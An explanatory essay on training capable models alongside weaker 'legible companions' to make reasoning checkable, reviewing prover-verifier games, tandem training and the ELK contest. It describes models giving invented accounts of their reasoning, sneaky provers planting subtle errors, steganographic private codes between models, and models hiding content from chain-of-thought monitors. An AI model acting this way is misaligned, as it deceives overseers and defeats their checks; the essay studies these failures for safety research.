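# Does training alongside a legible companion change a capable model's internal strategy?

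## What is a legible companion, and what would count as a change of strategy?

Training with a legible companion is a family of methods for making the work of strong AI models easier to check. Developers train a capable model on a task, often mathematics, and base part of its reward on a second model, the companion, which is weaker or easier to read. The companion may, for instance, judge the capable model's solutions or complete a half-finished one. The capable model then gets less reward for solutions the companion cannot follow. Researchers hope this will teach the capable model to solve problems in ways that people can check too. But the model might keep its own methods and learn only to write the sort of text the companion rewards, and the two results can look the same from the outside.

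### Training by reward

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) makes the successful attempts more likely. Before the answer, the model usually writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought. All the text so far is input for the next word, so the model can spread a calculation over many steps when it could not finish it in one. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, credits this written reasoning with a lot of what current models can do, but says they are also becoming much smarter without it.

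This reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a clear derivation earns no more than a muddled one that reaches the same answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects legibility, which is roughly how easily a reader can follow a solution and spot any errors in it. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics with correctness as the only goal, and gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones at the start of training, but were slower and less accurate on later ones. The model had begun solving each question several times, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

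ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a recent example of a capable model whose writing is hard to read. While playing unfamiliar puzzle games, the OpenAI model kept notes in its own shorthand, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A patient reader with the game on the screen can work out that this is an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms, but checking a thousand such lines would be much harder.

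Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, but also no reason to make it unreadable, and the reasoning gets worse on only some tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tracked whether cutting the written reasoning short changed the model's answer, and whether an outside model could settle on an answer from the reasoning alone. The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, probably because many of the other tasks never needed written reasoning. A version of the model that answered directly did about as well on them. When Yu and colleagues added the two measures to the reward, both improved and accuracy held,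 so a model can learn to write more usable reasoning if training rewards it.

### The joint objective

A companion is one way of paying for it. In its simplest form, the training goal becomes

J = task success + λ × companion term

Task success is the average score for correct answers. The companion term measures how well the companion does or how far it agrees, such as the probability it gives to a solution's being correct or how well it predicts the capable model's next word. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the companion term counts relative to task success. At λ = 0, the companion has no effect and training is ordinary. At λ = 0.1, with both terms running from 0 to 1, giving up one correct answer in a hundred increases the combined score if it raises the companion term by more than 0.1. At a very large λ, correctness hardly counts, and the best policy is to maximize the companion term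 whether or not the answers are correct.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared penalty weights using competition mathematics problems. They penalised a model for departing from the word-by-word predictions of an earlier, weaker copy of itself. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty had almost no effect. The model solved 55.2% of problems within four attempts, against 55.6% without the penalty, and the weaker copy predicted its reasoning no better than before. With a weight of 0.1, the reasoning became more predictable and the score fell to about 50%. Each score has an error of about two points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Researchers call accuracy lost in this way a legibility tax.

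The formula is a general template, and published methods depart from it. Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with a reward that has no separate λ. It is essentially the companion's own score, positive for a correct solution and negative for a wrong one, with a flat penalty for anything the companion finds less convincing than average. In the main method of Jiao and colleagues, the two models write each solution together and receive one reward for it, so the companion's influence is part of the task-success term. How often the companion writes plays the role of λ, and each word is equally likely to come from either model.

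### What kind of companion

Companions fill four roles in this literature:

- Checking answers: the companion reads a finished solution and estimates whether it is correct, as in prover-verifier games.
- Continuing the work: the companion takes over partway through, and the reward depends on where the pair ends up, as in tandem training.
- Learning together: both models train, and the progress or predictions of each feed into the other's training signal.
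- Standing in: a simple model that a person can read in full, such as a short list of rules, imitates the capable model, which earns more when the imitation is close.

A person usually can't read the inner workings of a companion described as legible. The checker in Kirchner and colleagues' main runs used about a thousandth of the capable model's computing power in initial training, but it was a neural network from the same GPT-4 family and just as opaque inside. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, paired a Llama-2 model specialised in school mathematics, which solved 39% of the test problems, with a general Llama-2 model that solved 24%. These companions are weak, which is different from being transparent. They serve as proxies for human readers because they are cheap to run, can work without breaks and are available in any size. A companion is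 transparent if a person can trace its verdicts to rules. Kirchner and colleagues cite an example from 2024, in which Amit and colleagues trained language models against a hand-defined verifier. A program that checks formal proofs is also a strict and transparent proxy, but it isn't weak in any interesting sense.

When a model satisfies a set of written rules, a person knows what it has satisfied. A high score from a small network shows only that the network rated the output highly, so we need separate evidence that people can check it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger ones and recorded how often they could reach the right answer. The two small models ranked the 12 in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), and reasoning from the more accurate strong models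 tended to be slightly less useful to them. These results are encouraging for using small models to measure legibility, but they don't show whether a person would rank the 12 the same way.

Companions also differ in whether they train. A frozen companion keeps its weights fixed while the capable model learns, as in both tandem studies. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the companion's blind spots also stay fixed, and the capable model has the whole training run to find them. A co-trained companion can learn to correct its blind spots, but the two models may settle on a private code that no outsider can read. West and colleagues see this risk in any version of their method that trains both partners, and recommend anchoring them to human language. Kirchner and colleagues use a design between the two. The checker stays fixed while the capable model trains, and then a new checker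 starts from the original weights and learns from a wider collection of solutions, including deliberately misleading ones.

### Three outcomes, one page

If training raises the companion's scores, three different things may have happened. An example from West and colleagues helps to separate them. The task is to prove that the first n whole numbers sum to n(n+1)/2.

To prove that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2, a model that knows advanced mathematics might begin with a generating function, a power series that stores a sequence in its coefficients. The series x + 2x² + 3x³ + … stores 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it equals x/(1−x)². Dividing by 1−x turns each coefficient into a running total, so the sum of the first n numbers is the coefficient of xⁿ in x/(1−x)³. The standard expansion of that expression gives n(n+1)/2. This proof is correct, but most people who last saw algebra at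 school wouldn't be able to follow it. Induction is easier to follow. For n = 1 the formula gives 1, which is right. If it holds for n, then adding the next number gives n(n+1)/2 + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2, which is the same formula for n+1, so it holds for every n.

Before training with the companion, then, the model writes the first proof. Afterwards it writes the second. What has changed?

One possibility is a strategy change, in which the model now gets its result by checking the first case and the step from each case to the next, and the page records that work. Another is retelling, in which the model still works through the power series, either in its internal computation or in scratch text that the companion never sees, and then writes an induction proof for the reader. That proof is valid and anyone can check it, but the model didn't use it to get the result. The last possibility is surface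 agreement, in which the model has learned that pages with a "base case" and an "inductive step" score well, and produces a page of that shape. Because this theorem is a standard textbook result, the page also has the right algebra.

All three models can print the same proof word for word, so catching the third requires a different problem. One can ask for a proof that the sum is n(n+1)/2 + 1, which is false. The inductive step still holds, because the extra 1 appears on both sides of the equation, but the base case fails, because the formula gives 2 for n = 1. A model that uses induction stops at the base case, and one that works by power series stops when it derives a different formula. A model that has only learned what induction proofs look like writes that the base case holds and continues with correct algebra. Checkability, the formal version of legibility, therefore covers more than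 the solutions a model happens to offer, and no single proof can establish it. It requires the verifier to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, including those an adversary has built to fool it.

Changing the problem does not distinguish a change of strategy from a retelling, because both models give sound proofs and reject the false formula. Kirchner and colleagues state explicitly that their definition of legibility ignores how the model reasoned.

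Researchers have observed a gap between the method a model uses and the one it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude internally computed 36 + 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1 instead.

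Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, tested whether models use the working they write down. The models multiplied two-digit numbers by the school method, writing two partial products and then their sum. The researchers altered one product by a few units and checked whether the total changed with it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict when it would. For Qwen3-8B, about 82% of answers came with arithmetically coherent working. Based on the probe, these were made up of 58% of all cases, where the model added the written products, and another 24%, where it recalled the answer directly. The 24% may be a little high, because a model that repaired the altered product before adding would look like one that ignored it, but the coherent working evidently came from more than one method.

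Hong and colleagues distinguish a model that changes how it reasons from one that changes how it reports. This is close to the distinction between strategy change and retelling, except that a changed report can also be a more truthful account of the old method.

The categories can also overlap. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the fact, run a procedure and match the question to similar ones, all at once. If so, training may change how much the model relies on each route it already had. A change of strategy would then be a matter of degree, measured by how many answers depend on the readable route after training.

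Whether retelling is a failure depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true loses nothing from a retelling. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses retelling deliberately. One model solves the problem and then stays fixed, while a second learns to translate its solution into checkable form. This training doesn't update the solver, so its strategy cannot change. Kirchner and colleagues had proposed much the same arrangement, partly because they worried that pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions. A translation is a poor substitute for the original reasoning when the reader wants to look for signs of bad intent, or to predict what the model will do on a problem nobody can check. Pachocki says OpenAI addresses that need by leaving the chain of thought unsupervised,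 so that training gives the model no direct incentive to conceal anything there. A companion that scores the chain of thought at least partly restores that incentive.

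## Why might the pressure reach the strategy, and why might it stop at the surface?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, offered prizes for ways to train a model to report what it has worked out, even when a person would expect to hear something else. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Many of the entries used a second model much as companion training does, so the organisers' objections apply to companions too.

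### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that posed the problem, describes a model that predicts what cameras will record. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some actions look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, but nobody could tell from the predicted recording.

The contest's standard example is a vault with a diamond in it. A robber puts up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond still in place, then steals the diamond. People want to use the predicting model to find out whether the diamond is still there, so they add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions in words. They train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer.

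Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms, so it answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it answers that the diamond is there. The two give the same answer wherever the human labellers are right, so the labels can't favour the translator. The simulator may also be much easier to learn. The organisers told entrants to suppose that the predictor's model of the world is far larger than a human's, and that each human concept depends on a big share of it. Translation would then take far more computation than guessing what people believe.

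A capable model that solves a problem in its own way and then writes whatever its reader will accept acts like the human simulator in ELK. Unlike most ELK proposals, companion training can also change how the model solves the problem. Those proposals train only the reporter and leave the predictor unchanged, so at best they could produce an honest account of an alien method.

### Making the reporter useful to another model

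According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the largest group of winning entries proposed training a reporter to be useful to an auxiliary AI. The auxiliary AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal activity, and the reporter gets more reward when the auxiliary AI does well. An earlier, simpler idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, but a reporter can vary its answers at random. Random answers would not help the auxiliary AI, while a direct translator's answers would, because they contain real information in a convenient form.

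The organisers found this most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computing power, because a strong model might recover information even from answers that look random, while a weak one needs the information in a form it can easily use. This is a theoretical reason to prefer a weak companion, in addition to the compute it saves. Replacing the auxiliary model with a person doesn't work as well. Someone who predicts the future with a human model of the world may get more help from a human simulator, because the simulator's answers assume that the world works as people expect.

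Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize in this group with a proposal that does reach the method. It forces the predictor to use human concepts:

1. A reporter takes in the first half of a video and offers an interface that answers questions about it in ordinary language.
2. A second component has to predict the rest of the video. It can learn about the first half only by putting questions to the reporter.
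3. The error in the prediction trains both. The second component learns by reinforcement which questions to ask.
4. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its language ordinary.

Knowledge reaches the second component only through the question-and-answer interface. Suppose the robber's screen tears an hour later. A human simulator will have answered that the diamond is on its pedestal and that nothing stands in front of the camera, so the second component has no reason to predict a tear. A direct translator mentions the screen, which improves the prediction. As long as some training videos require more understanding than people have, training to reduce prediction error favours the direct translator. The second component also ends up predicting with human concepts, because it receives no others.

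That argument assumes that human concepts can express everything the prediction needs. Where they can't, accuracy falls, though the three proposers thought the loss might be small if a high-level summary of the scene is enough. They also noticed that the second component could get around the bottleneck by querying for the input, recovering the raw picture piece by piece, and doing its own opaque computation on it.

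The organisers' main objection was steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. If a reporter can word each answer in eight ways, its choice of wording carries three extra bits per answer, or 300 bits over a hundred answers, and no human reader would notice. A reporter can also give arbitrary answers to questions where people are unsure of the truth, and use the pattern as a code. West and colleagues warn of this private code when both partners train.

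Partial remedies include stripping out differences of wording, allowing only short answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. Krakovna suggested a penalty on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the reporter's output is. An honest reporter that always uses the same wording incurs no penalty for its wording, while one that uses all eight wordings equally often is penalized for three bits per answer. This works if hidden messages make the output less predictable than the truth would, but Krakovna agreed that it does not solve the general problem.

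In the organisers' harder counterexample, the reporter hides its message in its choice of an imaginary world that fits everything people can see. It might, for example, invent consistent facts about the far side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions would stop that trick, but the visible evidence also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, which is what people want to ask about. An entropy penalty helps little if the invented answers vary no more than the true ones.

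Another counterexample is relevant to companions that take over part of the work. Some entrants proposed that the predictor pass a half-finished problem to a helper that reasons in human concepts, hoping that the helper would do useful work only if the description was honest. The Alignment Research Center answered that the predictor could describe an imaginary room containing a computer that is running a calculation with a very important output. The helper would then carry out the calculation, giving the predictor the result it needs even though the description has almost nothing to do with the real world.

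Starting early does not guarantee an honest reporter either. A weak predictor may be simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, and small updates might keep the reporter honest as the predictor improves. But the predictor may acquire a second way of predicting and gradually rely on it more. The reporter then has to learn a new translation or add a human simulator for the new part, and the simulator may be easier. In that case, the organisers expected the reporter to mix direct translation with human simulation.

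These are worst-case arguments. The organisers count a proposal as broken if they can describe a possible world, however unlikely, in which it fails. So the counterexamples show that usefulness to another model can't guarantee an honest account, but not how often training would go wrong.

### What would human concepts cost?

Several people in the contest discussions thought it would be a serious mistake to change how the predictor trains. Its strange concepts may be what makes it efficient, and a developer who insisted on human concepts would lose to one who didn't. Spending more on the reporter is much cheaper. If the reporter costs a tenth as much to train as the predictor, doubling the reporter's budget adds only a tenth of the predictor's cost. Kim and Lee's arrangement, with a fixed solver and a separate translator, follows the same logic.

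One commenter disagreed, having proposed training the main model so that many different student models could use its internal representations, with human readers as a special case. The commenter thought a separate reporter module was a bad idea because it would leave the main model's training goal unchanged, and compared it to training only the final layer of a language model.

The commenter gave two reasons to expect little loss of capability, or even a gain. First, if small models learn easily from a large one, its developer can sell nearly the same ability at a lower price. Second, each training update has to change the right parts of a network, which is hard when every part depends on every other. A network made of separate parts with stable connections should be easier to improve, just as a large software project is easier to change when its components have clear interfaces.

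This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it was supported by analogy, including comparisons with the brain. The commenter also accepted that a network that a training algorithm can easily improve may still be hard for a person to understand. A variety of students would probably make a private code harder to maintain, although students that are also being trained could all learn the same code.

### When the text carries the work

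A companion usually sees text, so its influence on the capable model's strategy depends on whether that model needs the text to reach its answer. If it does, a reward that changes the text must also change at least part of the computation. Otherwise, the reward may change only the model's written explanation.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on monitoring, raises both possibilities in its introduction. It states that asking a language model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into words. But when an ordinary language model reasons only because a prompt told it to, that reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other output. The text can therefore serve as the model's working memory and can also be shaped to make a good impression on the reader.

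Suppose a table lists towns and, next to each one, the town that follows it. A language model has to work out where a traveller will be after 50 steps. Language models send their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, so suppose this one can follow only ten steps in a single pass. It can't answer at once, but it can write down where the traveller is after 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps and finish on the next pass. Changing one of those towns would normally change the answer. Now suppose the companion can follow only five steps at a time, and the model gets more reward when the companion can keep up. To get that reward, the model has to write down a town every five steps instead of every ten. If it then uses the extra towns to work out the answer, its method has changed.

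With eight steps, the model has the answer before it writes anything. It may list all eight towns for the companion, and the list may be accurate, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

Even in the 50-step case, the text has to hold only what the model can't carry forward internally. Any steps the model takes between two written towns stay hidden. The model could also write the towns in its own shorthand, so the text can be necessary and still unreadable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning on legibility and on coverage, which is whether it includes all the reasoning the answer needs. A list of all eight towns would score well on both. The paper separates these scores from the question of whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

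### How much models can do without writing

The argument that a model depends on its written reasoning is strongest for problems it can't solve without writing that reasoning out, and the range of those problems is shrinking. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model that writes no reasoning succeeds at it half the time. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics, with the horizon doubling every nine months. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a broader set of 43 benchmarks and 14 models going back to 2019. It put GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and the doubling time at about a year.

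GPT-6 Astra went far beyond that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used 37 of the same benchmarks, gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to 30 would have taken more than three years, but both models date from 2026. The earlier study's median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and too few of the questions are hard enough. Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that need many sequential steps, including lookup chains much like the traveller's.

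The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, says that without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems of about six minutes. The Astra estimate cites an AISI figure of 30 minutes for mathematics, so the exact number is unsettled. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

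Ordinary progress seems to cause much of the improvement in silent reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better silent reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after its first stage of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten is like choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new base model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues from several sources that doing so reliably improves silent reasoning.

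Some architectural changes also help. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its internal activity through the same layers more than once. In the traveller example, that would be like following twenty steps per pass instead of the old model's ten.

OpenAI also studied how well models control what their written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase that control. In AISI's tests, as 凤凰网 describes them, models were told to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. A model that reasons silently and controls its text well has the abilities that retelling requires, at least on short problems.

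How far companion experiments generalise depends partly on whether the model needs its written steps to solve the problem. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics, and a model of that time may well have needed them. Astra could probably solve most such problems silently, so the same reward would put much less pressure on its method.

A model that can work without written reasoning may still rely on it, and training can affect how much. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Its reasoning supplies one bit of information if it reveals which answer is coming, and none if it looks the same either way. The reward requires neither a companion nor correct answers. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning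 had become less informative. In models without that loss, it also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

That result is evidence that pressure on text can change more than the surface, but it doesn't establish a change of strategy. Reasoning can be informative because the answer follows from it, or because the model reached the answer first and then wrote something to match. Only tests that alter the text can distinguish these two cases.

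### How large would λ have to be?

The joint objective from the previous section, J = task success + λ × companion term, lets us compare the two outcomes directly. In a hypothetical example, a legible method scores 0.80 on the task and 0.90 with the companion. An opaque method scores 0.90 on the task, and the model's invented account scores 0.85 with the companion.

Legible method: J = 0.80 + 0.90λ

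Opaque method with an invented account: J = 0.90 + 0.85λ

The legible method wins only if 0.05λ is greater than 0.10, so λ must exceed 2. If the companion were better at spotting invented accounts, and the account scored only 0.40, the legible method would win when 0.50λ is greater than 0.10, so λ would only have to exceed 0.2.

In general, the threshold for λ is the opaque method's advantage on the task divided by the legible method's advantage with the companion. If the invented account does as well with the companion as the real method, no value of λ is large enough. If the legible method is as accurate as the opaque one, as the commenter in the ELK discussions hoped, any positive λ is enough. If the model can't solve the problem without readable steps, the opaque method's task score drops, and at 0.50 it loses to the legible method even when λ is zero.

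Improving the companion is a better remedy than raising λ, because a larger λ gives more weight to anything that raises the companion's score, whether or not it makes the solution easier to check. At λ = 2.5, a trick that adds 0.05 to that score counts as much as 12.5 more correct answers per hundred.

The threshold also determines only which method earns more, and training may not find that method. Suppose that the model starts with the opaque method and rough notes that score 0.30 with the companion, and that λ is 3. Its total is 1.80. Adding the invented account that scores 0.85 would raise this to 3.45, and switching to the legible method would raise it to 3.50, so the model can get nearly all of the gain without changing its method. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so a model that often writes plausible explanations and rarely uses the legible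 method will probably improve its explanations first. After that, it would gain only 0.05 by switching to the legible method. With the sharper companion, the invented account raises the total only to 2.10, which leaves 1.40 to gain by switching.

Better silent reasoning would raise the opaque method's score on the task. If that score went from 0.90 to 0.95 and the legible method stayed at 0.80, the threshold would rise from 2 to 3 with the first companion and from 0.2 to 0.3 with the sharper one.

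## What happens when the companion checks the answers?

A companion that is good at spotting invented accounts lets the legible method win at a much smaller λ. Researchers use prover-verifier games to improve the companion during training, with the capable model as the prover and the companion as the verifier. The companion rates finished solutions. The capable model spends part of its training learning to write wrong solutions that get high ratings, and the companion then trains on those as well.

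### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for the right answer. The prover earns reward when the verifier leans towards yes, even if the right answer is no. The two therefore cooperate on questions whose answer is yes and compete on the rest. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier can't send one back.

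The order in which the prover and verifier fix their strategies matters, because the second can adapt to the first. Suppose the prover goes first and half the answers are yes. Its loss on each question is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier assigns to yes. If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best guess is always 0.5, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the messages reveal the answers, the verifier might assign 0.99 when the answer is yes and 0.01 when it is no. The prover's losses are then 0.01 and 4.61, for an average of 2.31. So the prover does better by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people can't tell what is true.

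If the verifier goes first, it can commit to accepting only claims it can check. The prover's best response is then to send a checkable proof whenever one exists. When the leader chooses with the follower's best response in mind, and neither can do better by changing strategy, the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play. They proved that reaching equilibrium is the same as finding a reliable proof system only for the two orders in which the verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question. A verifier that sees the question first can commit to the right answer without needing a proof. If both players choose at once, a good proof system is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores every message.

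The researchers also tried the game on small pictures, each containing one red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour but could see only part of the picture, and the prover could tell it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover's messages against it. The verifier still accepted almost no false claims, while another verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover, accepted all of them. A fully cooperative prover always signals the right answer, so the verifier can rely on any signal the two share and never has to look at the evidence. This is the same private code as before, and training with an opponent was enough to prevent it here.

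However, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the mathematical guarantee depends on restrictions on the strategies each player may use. They constructed a case without those restrictions in which a valid proof system exists, but being at equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. They also proposed games with several rounds of questions, which can in theory settle much harder problems than a single message can.

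### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers, where the verifier rates a written solution. Write π(x) for the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) for the verifier's rating of a solution z, from 0 to 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z is right and 0 if it is wrong. Checkability then has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
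- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same model family and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

In words, the prover solves every problem, the verifier accepts every solution, and no similar model can get a wrong answer accepted. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is bad.

Kim and Lee object that this version of completeness doesn't separate a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to write checkable solutions. A model can fail some problems and still write checkable solutions to the others. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever the solution's answer is correct.

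Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues relates these definitions to the game's equilibrium. The game has a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which should write incorrect ones. The verifier loses reward for any inaccurate rating. Each prover earns more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that fit, it earns more for a higher rating. If the verifier commits first, the players are at equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The main idea of the proof is that if the verifier gave even one wrong solution a rating above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, and the verifier would then lose reward.

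Real models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows a prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model generates text partly at random and can represent only some of those rules. Training may also never reach the equilibrium.

The proof also assumes an error-free verifier. Such a verifier could solve each problem itself and accept a solution containing only the answer, such as 45. Completeness and soundness would both hold without any legible reasoning. Any legibility the game produces therefore depends on the verifier being too weak to do without it, but the theorem places no limit on the verifier's ability.

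In practice, Kirchner and colleagues look for approximate versions of both properties. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should reject most wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks. This is much weaker than soundness against every prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes a guarantee that covers every prover strategy from a low average error. Stronger guarantees are possible in restricted settings. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a verifier can learn never to accept faulty reasoning if there are finitely many possible reasoning steps and a trusted source supplies correct examples.

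### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems, including about 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. They split the problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover, so that the two never trained on the same question. Each round then went as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and learns to score the correct one higher. The solutions come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
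2. The prover also starts from its original weights. Its prompt gives it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.
3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against the verifier, which stays fixed.
4. The new prover's solutions, from both roles, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

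A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example for the verifier in the next. Nothing else carries over between rounds, so when the prover from round five is better than the prover from round one, the improvement comes from the verifier it trained against.

Both roles use the same network with different prompts, which avoids training a separate model for each. But the helpful role became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because the same weights were also learning to produce wrong answers.

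### Two ways to reward the prover

The prover's reward has to combine how convincing a solution is with whether it fits the assigned role. Kirchner and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Their signed relative convincingness reward subtracts the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem from each solution's score. A solution at or below average gets −1. An above-average solution gets the difference if it fits the role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. The simpler correctness-gated reward gives a solution the verifier's score if it fits the role, and a fixed penalty of −2 if it doesn't.

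Here is how the two would treat four invented solutions from a prover in the helpful role, with an average score of zero:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

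The signed relative reward gives the fairly convincing wrong solution a higher reward than the unconvincing correct one. This violates a condition of Theorem 1 that the correctness-gated reward essentially satisfies. But the signed relative reward worked better. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, whereas with the correctness-gated reward it needed less training in round three than in round one.

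The researchers suspect that the correctness-gated reward let the two roles develop different styles. The helpful solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier that recognizes the styles can score well without checking any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the signed relative reward, its guesses were almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, it could easily tell the roles apart throughout. This fits the explanation, although the researchers admit that they may not have found the best settings for the correctness-gated reward.

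### What people could check

The main experiment, reported in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), used problems that no longer challenge strong models. It started from the observation that training a model only for correctness makes its solutions less legible. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking heavily optimized solutions as when checking less optimized ones. Legibility fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

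For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. The contractors saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, the correctness-only model, and the helpful prover after each round. They had 45 seconds per solution, no calculator or scratch paper, and no feedback on whether their judgments were correct. The researchers dropped four contractors whose results looked like guessing. They also excluded problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, roughly a third in each round.

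Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the starting model, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Training therefore raised accuracy while leaving legibility about where it started. The 45-second limit favours solutions that are quick to read, and a reader with more time might rank them differently.

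The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see over the rounds. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In a sample from round one, the sneaky prover gets Shawna's age right and then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. In round three, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, gets 15 for Shawna's age, and correctly multiplies that by 5 to get 75. Someone who checks only the arithmetic in the second solution will find nothing wrong. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion stayed bad.

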